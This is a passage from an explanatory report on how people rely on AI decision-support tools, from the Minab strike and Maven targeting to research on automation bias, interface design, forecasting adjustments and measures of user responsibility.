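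The military may have lost a chance to learn from the strike while it was still fighting. It normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages, ending with a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and that CENTCOM had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed part of this, telling CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine.

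### Whether knowing about AI prevents over-reliance

The CENTCOM staff who expected an alert apparently misunderstood what Maven did. People who know more about AI might make fewer such mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each participant's background in AI, including knowledge and experience.

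People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who has read about AI's successes but not its failures may expect too much of it.

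The experiment can't show how often officers would follow wrong advice. Its participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Officers are trained, can consult other intelligence, work in teams under rules, and may have to answer for a mistake. These differences might make them more careful, but officers also work under time pressure and may have seen a system perform well for months.

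The experiment also does not show that teaching officers about AI would change their behaviour. The researchers did not assign people to learn more or less about AI, and those who already knew a lot may have differed in other ways, such as education. The trial with physicians in Pakistan gives some reason to doubt that teaching would help, since wrong advice misled them even after 20 hours of training in AI. CENTCOM staff may have needed to know something much more specific, namely whether Maven checked the age of the records it displayed.

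### How the same tools could reduce mistakes

Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab. Software can compare satellite images from different years for every building on a list, which people rarely have time to do. An internet search would also have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and having a person review anything suspicious.

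The earlier example of the ten officers shows how much this could help. Suppose software compares all 1,000 targets with public maps and recent imagery, and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 16 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 correct targets. The officers could check all 114 thoroughly in 5,130 of the 7,200 minutes they have. They would catch about 14 of the 20 errors, compared with about three when they chose targets at random.

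The benefit shrinks if commanders use faster software to attack more targets. With 5,000 targets and the same error rate, there would be 100 errors, and the software would flag 570 targets. The officers could still check only 160 of these and would catch about 20 errors, leaving around 80, compared with about six when there were 1,000 targets.

Maven also helps analysts review satellite images, which are too numerous for more staff alone to handle easily. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without software, most of those images would go unseen, including any that showed a school where a database listed a base. Better information about where civilians are could make some attacks safer for them. CSIS notes that decision-makers need to know about civilian populations and friendly forces in the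 region, and that Maven brings this information into the same interface.

The public evidence so far mostly shows that these tools make targeting faster. Nobody has published a comparison of how often US forces hit the wrong target with and without Maven. It would need to count total mistakes as well as mistakes per strike, since a system that halves the error rate but allows ten times as many strikes would lead to five times as many mistakes. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, and therefore don't get them.

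### Who is left to check

While the number of targets grew, the Pentagon cut the staff who specialised in protecting civilians. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, Hegseth's orders reduced these staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 across the department. CENTCOM's team fell from ten to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* quotes a former Pentagon official who saw the strike as a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

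Nobody can know whether the old team would have found the school. Ten people could not have checked 1,000 targets thoroughly on the first day of the war, but they might have done it beforehand. At 45 minutes per target, a team of ten would need about two weeks, and one person would need about 19 weeks. The team would also have had to persuade commanders to act on its findings. CNN's report of bypassed warnings suggests that this might have been difficult.

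In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in the target database, according to The Decoder. In April 2025 it examined the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its sensors and commanders, of which Maven is now a central part. Its findings, as summarised by CSIS, included restrictive data rules and limited awareness of the lessons from earlier experiments. These problems bear on Minab, where one analyst had the right information but could not get it into the relevant system.

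Hiring more reviewers might not help quickly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during the two decades the military focused on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely fill the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but verifying it takes people who can recognise a school in a satellite image and have the time to look.

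## Interface and workflow changes that alter reliance

Recruiting and training people who can catch a system's mistakes can take years. An organisation can more quickly change what the software shows, when it shows it, or what happens to the user's answer. But a change that makes users follow less of the system's advice, whether right or wrong, can do more harm than good.

Suppose a warning makes the hypothetical scan reader from earlier more sceptical, raising their accuracy from 40% to 50% when the advice is wrong but lowering it from 90% to 85% when it is right. If the system is right 90% of the time, the warning prevents one error in every 100 cases and causes 4.5. It improves overall accuracy only if the system is right less than two-thirds of the time. An experiment that reports only how often people accept wrong advice can therefore make a harmful change appear beneficial.

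### Explanations

An explanation gives the user some reason for the system's output, such as a highlighted area of an image or a list of the factors that counted most. A bad explanation often fails to alert the user to bad advice, though designers hope it will. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not help clinicians recognise wrong recommendations. In another experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

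An explanation can make a system seem competent even to someone who hasn't examined the explanation, and examining it may take as much work as doing the task. For example, if software estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains the total by listing a figure for each ingredient, the user still has to estimate the calories in every ingredient to check the explanation.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed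 route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, the drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted less of the AI's wrong advice. Their overall accuracy was also higher, so they had not just become more sceptical of all advice. In later experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted less wrong advice when they earned more for correct answers.

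Few explanations from real systems are as easy to check as a line through a maze. A highlighted area on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the tissue is cancerous. The maze explanations also made every AI mistake visible, whereas a real system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 paper by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in *Decision Support Systems*, suggests how explanations might increase reliance on wrong advice. In the study, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the advice. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the advice was right only half the time.

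Participants who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up right answers for wrong ones. Among people with the same attitudes to its competence and responsibility, those who found the system more transparent gave up fewer right answers. But this benefit did not fully offset the harm, and overall they followed both right and wrong advice more often.

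The evidence that explanations caused these shifts in trust and responsibility is weak. The researchers randomly assigned people to see explanations or not, but they measured attitudes with a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had already followed the system might have rated it as clearer, more competent and more responsible as a result. Seeing explanations correlated with trust and with responsibility at only about 0.10, which could easily be chance in a group of this size, and its correlation with giving up right answers was similarly small.

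### Making users think before they accept advice

Designers can add a step that makes users think, instead of adding information. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such steps, which they call cognitive forcing functions: making people decide before they see the AI's answer, making them wait for it, or showing it only if they ask. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these steps reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred might therefore reject the one that worked best.

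Having users decide before they see the system's answer keeps that answer from shaping their first impression, but the Swedish ear-infection experiment showed that it doesn't give an unsure user grounds to reject wrong advice. Deciding first is most useful when users know something the system doesn't and might otherwise forget to consider it. It also gives them practice and leaves a record that a hospital can use to measure how much the advice changes decisions. However, it adds time to every case, including the many that the system gets right.

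Deciding first can worsen under-reliance on numerical forecasts, because people often stay too close to their own estimate. In *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, Harvey (2005) considers it better to adjust the statistical forecast than to start from one's own. Where both forecasts exist, Harvey recommends taking a simple average. The planner in an earlier example gave the system's forecast too little weight, and a simple average would have reduced the typical error from about 14 units to about 11. Using the system's forecast alone would have reduced it further, but a company often doesn't know beforehand which source is more accurate.

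Questions may be a less demanding way to make users think. Fischer proposes a component that might ask a doctor whether they would recommend the same treatment if the patient were two years older. The answer could reveal that the recommendation depends on an arbitrary age threshold. Danry and colleagues found that explanations phrased as questions improved people's judgement. Fischer's proposal is still a hypothesis, though, and doctors might start to ignore questions that appear too often.

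### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Software can also leave the recommendation out. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed systems that present evidence for and against each option and let the user decide. For a patient with chest pain, such a system might list the findings for and against a heart attack, then do the same for other possible causes. The user has no recommendation to copy, but loses the benefit of copying one when the system's judgment is better.

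Fischer reports that when Cabitza and colleagues gave physicians evidence on both sides, the physicians liked the chance to reflect but were no more accurate. The forcing steps improved performance even though users disliked them, so in both cases popularity was a poor guide to performance.

Users seem to want to see the evidence behind an AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants could open the two documents the AI had used without leaving the page. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They rated the documents as the most useful source regardless of whether the AI was right, whether it was certain, or whether it gave an explanation. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the documents, while those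 who trusted it more made greater use of its explanations.

The experiment doesn't show how much access to the documents improved decisions, because everyone could open them. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. But participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time, so seeing respectable sources listed may have influenced them more than the contents did. Putting the evidence on the same page makes it easier to check, which should help if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right that people skip checks that take too much effort.

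How much software condenses the evidence can affect how long users spend looking at it. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues had people choose job applicants with the help of a dashboard. People who saw highly condensed data spent less time on the screen that displayed it. The researchers recommend showing less condensed data, though users then need more time to read it. That extra time would be hard to find in a targeting cell whose officers have only a minute or two for each proposal.

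### Displayed uncertainty

A system that shows its uncertainty on each case can help users choose which cases to decide themselves. Suppose the system is right on 95% of 800 easy cases and 60% of 200 hard ones, while the user is right on 75% of both. Following all its advice gives 880 correct decisions. If the display lets the user follow the system on the easy cases and decide the hard ones alone, the total rises to 910. Unlike a general warning, this display reduces reliance mainly where the advice is more likely to be wrong.

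The gain disappears if the user is also right on only 60% of the hard cases. It can turn into a loss if the system gives high scores to some of its worst advice. Warren and colleagues cite experiments in which showing uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice or reduced over-reliance. Some experiments expressed the uncertainty in numbers, while others put phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" before the answer.

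Showing users an algorithm's probabilities does not always prevent double counting, which Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists who could see them. The software might help more by showing the source of its uncertainty, as one version of the fact-checking system did by pointing out where the documents conflicted. A radiologist who learns that an uncertain score comes from a blurred part of the image can recognise a problem they have already taken into account.

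### Warnings and training with known errors

Kupfer and colleagues also tested what to tell users of a hiring system before they start. They gave one group general information about the system, told another that it could make errors, and told another that they were responsible for the decision. People warned about errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, though the most careful participants might have chosen better anyway.

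More checking doesn't necessarily improve decisions if users can't tell which advice is wrong. General warnings and courses did not stop people from following wrong advice in Vicente and Matute's experiments or in the trial with physicians in Pakistan.

Practice on cases with known errors might work better, because users could learn what the errors look like. Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants practise with the maze AI first, including on mazes it got wrong, and told them each time whether their own answer was right. In pilot tests, people behaved erratically until they became familiar with the AI. But everyone in the main experiments had this practice, so the results don't show how much it helped.

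Such training will be most useful if a system's errors follow a pattern that users can recognise. Planners who know that the dairy's forecasts leave out promotions agreed by telephone can correct the forecasts for those weeks and leave the rest alone. They could not choose which forecasts to change if they knew only that 10% were badly wrong. The training also has to be repeated when a new version of the software makes different mistakes.

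Feedback can continue after the training ends. Harvey recommends keeping records that show forecasters whether their past adjustments helped. This takes little work in a company that already stores its forecasts and sales, but much more in a hospital that has to follow up its patients.

### Using a planner's judgement without all of the planner's numbers

Azani and colleagues found that research on production planning has focused mainly on designing better algorithms. But forecasters have tested several ways to make better use of what planners know. In *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), van der Staak, Basten and colleagues studied more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions. They confirmed that planners judge the size of cuts better than the size of increases, and also found that planners were good at telling whether a statistical forecast was too high or too low.

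Light-touch forecasting uses the accurate parts of planners' judgement while involving planners as little as possible. In a simple version, a planner who expects higher sales would click "up" and the software would choose the size of the increase from past data. If increases of about 20% had worked best, a forecast of 100 would become 120, even if the planner would have typed 160. The planner could still enter cuts directly.

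The method's main benefit seems to be saving time. It was about as accurate as more traditional methods, and people in an online experiment spent 38% less time on planning than with ordinary adjustments. In the simple version, limiting the size of increases would reduce the damage when the original forecast was right, while keeping some of the benefit when it was too low. But a planner with good evidence that sales will rise by 60% could not pass on all of that information. A company could allow exceptions for such cases and ask for a reason.

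Companies can also let planners enter any number and correct it afterwards. If sales have typically risen by only half as much as planners expected, the software can halve the increases they enter. Fildes and colleagues found that correcting adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate. A method called Human-Guided Learning instead feeds planners' judgements into the model's training, and the model repeatedly adjusts the weight it gives them. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, which combines a laboratory experiment with a field study, reports that this was more accurate than letting planners adjust the forecast themselves.

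These methods take some control away from planners, who may resent it or start to exaggerate their increases if they learn that the software halves them. Letting planners choose between several models can make them more willing to accept the software's forecast, as it did for participants in laboratory experiments cited in *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on forecasting. Greater acceptance helps only if the software's forecasts are better than the ones people would have made themselves.

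### Why the best decision may not be the best advice

Users often override the recommendations they receive. In the first car-parts experiment, merchants overrode 71% of them. Yet designers usually calculate the best decision and recommend it, assuming that users will carry it out. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that following only part of a good plan can be worse than following all of it or none of it.

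In their basic model, a user follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they have always done:

actual behaviour = θ × recommended behaviour + (1 − θ) × usual behaviour

Their small example can describe a doctor choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. The new treatment is slightly better, but it needs different follow-up, and the doctor's usual follow-up would harm the patient. The system recommends both the new treatment and the right follow-up, and the doctor decides separately whether to accept each.

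| What the doctor does | Benefit to the patient | Chance if the doctor follows half of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar treatment | 0.50 | 50% |
| New treatment, right follow-up | 0.55 | 25% |
| New treatment, usual follow-up | −0.45 | 25% |

A doctor who always follows the system achieves 0.55, and one who always ignores it achieves 0.50. A doctor who follows half of the recommendations averages only 0.275. Even at 90% adherence, the average is 0.455, lower than with no system. Recommending the new treatment improves on 0.50 only if adherence is above 95%. Below that, the best advice is to keep using the familiar treatment, even though it isn't the best decision.

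Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to calculate the best recommendations for a given level of adherence, and prove that these never do worse than existing practice if the model is accurate. However, users who would have followed a better plan benefit less than they could have. Designers also have to estimate adherence, which may change when the advice changes.

In the model, users depart from the advice regardless of whether it is right. A doctor who rejects the new treatment only for patients who would react badly to it is much more useful than one who follows half of the advice at random. When the researchers change their example so that the doctor's usual follow-up is better than the system's, partial adherence can do better than either the system's plan or the doctor's usual practice.

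Software at the online retailer Alibaba recommended a box size to warehouse workers for each order. It didn't account for items that could be folded or squeezed, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule them. This reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. The time saved matters more, because a company can always reduce overrides by recommending whatever workers already do.

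### Showing planners the conflict and the alternatives

Planners may reject a plan because it breaks a rule they believe is fixed. In *The Fifth Column* (2026), DeJans describes introducing a planning system at a large, unnamed manufacturer, where dozens of planners had negotiated production using separate spreadsheets. At one meeting, a planner said the factory had to make at least 600 units of a popular product, another said no product could exceed 40% of output, and a third said the factory could make only 1,000 units in total. These requirements can't all hold, since 40% of 1,000 is 400.

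The planning software reported that no plan was possible and listed the three conflicting requirements. The planners could resolve the conflict by reducing the minimum to 400, raising the limit for one product to 60%, or expanding total capacity to 1,500. A planner eventually said that the minimum might be flexible if some deliveries could wait until the next month. Without the list, the planners might have dismissed the system as broken or quietly changed a number to get a plan.

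If a plan fell short of a requirement by s units, the system also subtracted a penalty of p × s from the plan's estimated profit, with p reflecting the requirement's importance. Planners could then see which requirements were expensive to keep. One manager dropped a three-year-old minimum purchase requirement that was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars in each planning cycle.

Finally, the software offered several plans with nearly the same profit. Planners could see, for example, that the third-best plan would cost 0.3% of the profit margin but avoid a difficult switch between products on the production line. They could use their knowledge of the factory to choose between plans without redoing the calculations by hand.

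DeJans reports that the company gained more than 40,000 units of output a year and nearly $400 million in profit over two years, while planning cycles shrank from weeks to hours. DeJans worked on the system, and there was no comparison group. The gains also reflect the introduction of a shared planning model, so they don't show how much the lists, prices and alternatives contributed. But these features address both kinds of mistaken reliance, because planners can find out that their objection is out of date and can avoid a recommended plan that would fail in practice.

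The features take more work than a single recommendation because someone has to set the penalties and planners have to compare the alternatives. They suit a monthly production plan better than a decision made in seconds.

### Chatbots compared with dashboards

A dashboard shows charts and tables that users search for themselves, while a chatbot finds the data and answers in words. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot built on GPT-4o to complete three tasks with the same invented factory data. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the harder ones required combining more information.

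| Task | Average score, chatbot | Average score, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chatbot saved time over the dashboard on the easy task. On the other two tasks, the differences in score and time could be due to chance. Managers found the work less demanding with the chatbot, but this advantage also shrank as the tasks got harder. The researchers suggest that a dashboard helps with complex tasks because it keeps the information in view, while chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may also have caught up through practice. A newer language model might do better on the hard task.

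The experiment did not measure how often managers accepted right and wrong answers from the chatbot, so it can't show which interface leads to better reliance. Managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's output alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first verify its answer with another analytical tool. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that a manager can ask a question in words and then inspect the data behind the answer. For an easy question, the check might take longer than the 37 seconds the chatbot saved, so checking makes most sense where a wrong answer would be expensive.

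## How much of the decision is the user's, and how responsible the user feels

A planner who accepts the system's recommendation every week formally decides how much yoghurt the dairy makes, but has no effect on the amount. Causal responsibility is how much the user's own contribution determines the final action, regardless of their formal role. Felt responsibility is how responsible users say or show they feel for the outcome. A user can have high causal responsibility and low felt responsibility, or the reverse.

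### Measuring the user's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures the user's share of causal responsibility by how hard it is to predict the final action from the system's output. The share ranges from 0, when the output fully predicts the action, to 1, when the output doesn't help predict it at all.

For values in between, they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a yes-or-no outcome is "yes" with probability p, its entropy is

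H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A guaranteed outcome has an entropy of 0. If one of two outcomes occurs 80% of the time, the entropy is about 0.72 bits, because an observer can usually, but not always, guess the result.

The user's share is then

share = H(action given the system's output) / H(action)

The numerator is an observer's average uncertainty about the action when they know the system's output. The denominator is their uncertainty when they don't know it.

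Suppose software recommends a biopsy for half of all patients, and a doctor overrides 20% of the recommendations for a biopsy and 20% of those against. Half of the patients still get a biopsy, so an observer who hasn't seen the advice faces 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision. An observer who has seen it can predict the decision 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits. The doctor's share of the decision is the ratio of the two, 0.72. If the doctor overrides only 5% of the recommendations of each kind, the share is about 0.29. The share is much higher than the override rate because even occasional overrides leave an observer unsure about each decision.

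Douer and Meyer write the share as H(X/Y)/H(X), where X is the user's choice and Y is the system's output. The first slash means "given" and the second means "divided by". They also write it as H(Z/Y)/H(Z), where Z is the action carried out. The two ratios are equal when the user has the final word, because Z is then the same as X.

The top line equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about the choice and the output together minus the uncertainty about the output. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), a later paper that tests the model, prints H(X,Y) − H(X) instead. This must be a slip, because that expression gives the uncertainty about the output when the choice is known. The two expressions are equal in the biopsy example, where advice and decisions are both evenly split, but not always.

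Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to attack to an operator. They assume the operator makes the best possible use of the system. The operator's share then depends mainly on whether the operator or the system is better at telling targets from other objects. In their calculations, the share is below 20% when the system's sensitivity (the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations) is more than twice the operator's, and close to 0 when the system's sensitivity is three times the operator's.

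The operator's share rises if the system's designers weigh the costs of errors very differently from the operator. It can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even when the system is three times as sensitive as the operator. An operator who cares much more about civilian deaths than the designers did has good reason to rely less on the system's classifications.

In the model, the operator's share of the decision is the same whether they must approve each attack or can only veto it, because the model does not account for time. A real operator with a few seconds to veto an attack may have much less influence than one whose approval the system must wait for.

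### What a high or low share means

A user can have a large share of the decision without adding anything useful. Suppose a system's advice is evenly split between yes and no and is right 95% of the time, with wrong yeses and wrong noes equally common.

| User | Advice the user departs from | User's share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all advice | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Corrects every error and changes nothing else | 5% | 0.29 | 100% |
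| Departs from advice at random | 5% | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 | 5% |

A user who decides by flipping a coin has the highest possible share of the decision but does far worse than the system alone. A perfect reviewer has the same share as someone who overrides the system at random. A user who always does the opposite of the advice has a share of 0, because an observer who knows the advice can predict every action, yet this user is wrong whenever the system is right.

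A low share can also be misleading, because users can agree with advice that hasn't influenced them, as the MRI radiologists in the study by Campagner and colleagues mostly did. If the user and the system are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the user's share of the decision is about 0.68, even if the user never looks at the advice. The share measures only what Douer and Meyer call the user's "unique" contribution, and in this example much of the user's contribution overlaps with the system's.

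The share also doesn't capture what a user would have done in other circumstances. In a month when the software makes no mistakes, a doctor who carefully checks every recommendation and agrees each time has a share of 0. A doctor who checks nothing also has a share of 0, although only the first doctor would have stopped a bad recommendation.

Douer and Meyer claim that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility, but not that a large share of it is enough. The measure is most useful as a warning. If officers approve nearly everything a targeting system proposes, their share will be close to 0, and their commander should find out whether they really check the proposals before approving them.

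The share is also an average over many cases, so it can't show who caused a particular accident. An officer who almost always follows the system may have overridden it on the one occasion when civilians were killed. And the measure assumes that the user's behaviour stays the same over time, which is doubtful if trust and skill change with use. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it stabilises.

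### Predicted, actual and felt shares

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green square showed whether the system classified the item as defective. The student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether the decision was right.

The researchers gave half of the students rectangles that were harder to tell apart. Working alone, these students could expect to get about 69% right, and the others about 87%. Every student judged 100 items with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with a system that was right 87% of the time, then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. The table shows the share of the decision that students would have had if they had made the best possible use of the system, the share they actually had,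 and their ratings.

| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Actual share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except when less accurate students used the more accurate system. These students should have left nearly everything to the system, but their actual share of the decisions was almost four times the predicted share. Taking this larger part made their decisions worse than the system's would have been alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability.

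In a second experiment, 30 students who were poor at the task used two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One system weighted errors the same way the students' pay did. The other was so cautious that it flagged almost every defective item but also 65% of the good ones. With the cautious system, the students' share of the decision was 85%, compared with the model's prediction of 73%. With the system that matched their pay, their share was 43%, while the model again predicted 12%.

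Across the six combinations of students and systems, the correlation between predicted and actual shares was 0.98, even though two of the six predictions were too low by more than 30 percentage points. A correlation shows whether predicted and actual shares rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. The model is good at predicting which arrangement will leave users with more of the decision, but less good at predicting how large their share will be.

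How much the students felt they had contributed also closely followed their actual share (the group averages correlated at 0.94). They seem to have based their ratings mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed, but in this task the two usually went together. A user who wrongly believed that a system was excellent might therefore underestimate their own part in its mistakes.

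The questions covered how much the student had contributed, such as whether they had relied more on the system than on their own abilities, but not whether they would accept blame for a defective item. Students separately rated whether a person using the system "remains responsible" for the process, and these ratings stayed higher. For the more accurate system, less accurate students rated this statement 4.3 but their own contribution only 2.5. The questions were worded too differently for a strict comparison, but people may well think that someone who contributes little to a decision is still answerable for it.

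Users who don't get immediate feedback on every case, as the students did, would find it harder to judge how much they were contributing.

### Whether advice makes people feel less responsible

In psychology, the sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own actions and their effects. *Rethinking personhood and agency* explains that this sense depends on timing, context and expectations as well as on what a person actually causes, so people can feel in control when they aren't, or feel they have no control when they play a central part.

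In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack in scenarios with different risks to civilians, allied troops and infrastructure. In some blocks, an AI gave a recommendation after participants had studied the scenario. After seeing the outcome of each decision, participants rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

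Participants' average rating of how responsible they felt was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. The difference was statistically significant but small, about six points on a 200-point scale, and participants with the AI still felt mostly responsible. Time pressure had a smaller effect. Ratings averaged 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had four. The researchers reported only one effect on how often people attacked, which was the type of scenario, so there is no sign that the drop in felt responsibility changed their decisions.

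*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, found a similar drop in the responsibility cadets reported when advised by either an aggressive or a conservative AI, but an indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult scenarios. In this study, the advice did influence decisions in those scenarios.

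Indirect measures often rely on temporal binding, people's tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they feel they caused the effect. Self-reports and indirect measures also diverged in *Working with an online artificial partner enhances implicit and reduces explicit sense of agency*, by Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026). People who did a simple task alongside an artificial partner said they felt less in control, but their estimates of time intervals suggested a stronger sense of agency. According to PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, a second experiment with 102 people replicated this.

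It isn't clear which measure matters more for behaviour. What people say about their responsibility is probably closer to what an employer or court would ask about, but it may partly reflect what they think they should say. The partner in those experiments could also act, whereas a decision-support system only advises.

Sharing a decision may reduce felt responsibility whether the partner is a machine or a person. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which some players decide how to divide money and the others have no say. Each decision was made jointly by a person and a partner, who was either another person or a machine. They found no effect of the type of partner on how responsible or guilty people felt. The drone experiments compared having an AI with having no help, so their results are compatible with this one.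 A cadet advised by a fellow officer might also have felt slightly less responsible.

People may sometimes involve an AI in a decision because it lets them feel less responsible. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who chose to involve an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. But because participants chose whether to involve the AI, some may have already decided to give less and used it as an excuse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that involving an AI made people less generous.

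### How much choice people need to feel responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examines how felt responsibility changes as a system narrows the user's options. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action was available in the first nine emergencies. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

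People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

Participants with only one available action could still reject it, but doing so would not have saved the drone. In every group, participants rejected all the available actions in at most a few percent of decisions. An officer who can only approve a proposed strike or let the target escape is in a somewhat similar position, though not attacking can be the right decision in war.

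The restrictions improved accuracy only when they left a single action, so the group that performed best also felt least responsible. In this task, the AI could have chosen the action itself with no loss of accuracy, so requiring the person's approval did little except make them someone to blame. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer pseudo-choices, such as one sensible action and one absurd one, to make people feel responsible without giving them real influence.

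Feeling responsible may not be enough to make people intervene. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car. Their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Those who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware of the traffic around them. An organisation that wants users to catch errors should therefore measure whether they do, as well as whether they feel responsible. The interface can also affect how responsible users feel, as in the car-price experiment, where people who found explanations clearer tended to hold the system more responsible.

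### When an error costs more after an override

A user may follow advice they believe is wrong because they expect to suffer more for an error if they went against the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Advice usually affects a decision by changing what the user believes, but in their model it also changes what the user stands to lose. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face public anger if the defendant commits a crime, even if the judge had good reasons. Users may also feel worse about a mistake if they could have avoided it by following the advice.

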